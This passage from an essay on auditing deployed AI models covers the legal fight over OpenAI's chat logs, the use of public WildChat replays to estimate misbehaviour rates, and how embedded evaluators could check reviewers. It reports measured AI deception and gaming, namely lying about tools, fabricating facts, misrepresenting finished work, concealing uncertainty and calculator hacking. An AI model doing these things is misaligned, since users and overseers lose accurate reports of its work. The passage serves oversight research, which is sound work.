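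In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her telling the two sides to agree on how to de-identify them. The logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A sample taken after the filter was introduced would have shown less of the behaviour the plaintiffs wanted to measure.

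The publishers asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years whether it could search its logs and training data for their content. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) carries a report of the motion by the Times, which is a plaintiff. OpenAI denied the accusation in August. The sanctions could bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations as evidence, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). At the start of November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

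The case shows that a stored random sample can end up with other parties, though it doesn't give any company permission to read its users' conversations for an audit. If a company keeps old audit transcripts so that it can run new graders on them, a future opponent may demand those transcripts. The company could reduce that risk by deleting the text after a fixed period and keeping only the graders' verdicts, but it could then no longer compare old and new models with the same grader.

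### What outside auditors can use

Researchers outside AI companies usually cannot see private traffic. The main candidate for a substitute is WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for explicit permission to publish their de-identified chats. An auditor can replay these conversations with a current model, as OpenAI does with private ones.

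Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations with each of three models to predict how often the models would misbehave. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private data. If a behaviour occurs in 100 of every 100,000 turns, a typical prediction would be about 41 or 244 from WildChat, and about 57 or 175 from private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

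In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The predictions preserved much of the difference between common and rare behaviours, and the replays reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate. But a single prediction could be far off, since the range covering 95% of them extended to a factor of about 11 above or below the real rate.

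WildChat works worst for the behaviors that matter most in an audit for deception. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as especially relevant to agents, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and misrepresenting finished work. The raw errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as those for the others. A few extreme misses may explain this ratio, because the average factor for all the misalignment categories was only 3.6. Still, chats from 2023 contain little tool use, so models had few chances to lie about it. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

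Outsiders also seldom see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because an overconfident answer looks like any other confident answer unless the reader knows the model had doubts.

Public data let researchers compare different companies' models on the same prompts, which private data do not. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to mark any misaligned answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in an Anthropic researcher's published results from artificial test conversations, and the two studies ranked them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also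 an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better test.

Auditors would have better access if they worked inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in 2026 to embed outside evaluators, but it is unclear whether either pledge covers random samples of customer traffic. Evaluators could test unreleased models and attend safety meetings without seeing any ordinary conversations. If they received only the transcripts that a company's monitor had flagged, they could not check what the monitor had missed, just as the Times could not have checked what the search had missed under OpenAI's October offer.

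Embedded evaluators could do much of an audit without reading users' conversations. They could choose the random numbers that select the sample, check how many transcripts each exclusion removed, and add their own deceptive transcripts to the review queue. The company's reviewers would read the queue, and the evaluators could calculate what share of the added transcripts the reviewers identified as deceptive. To check the reviewers' verdicts on real transcripts, the evaluators would need to read some of those transcripts, and the company's terms and contracts would have to permit this before the company drew the sample.
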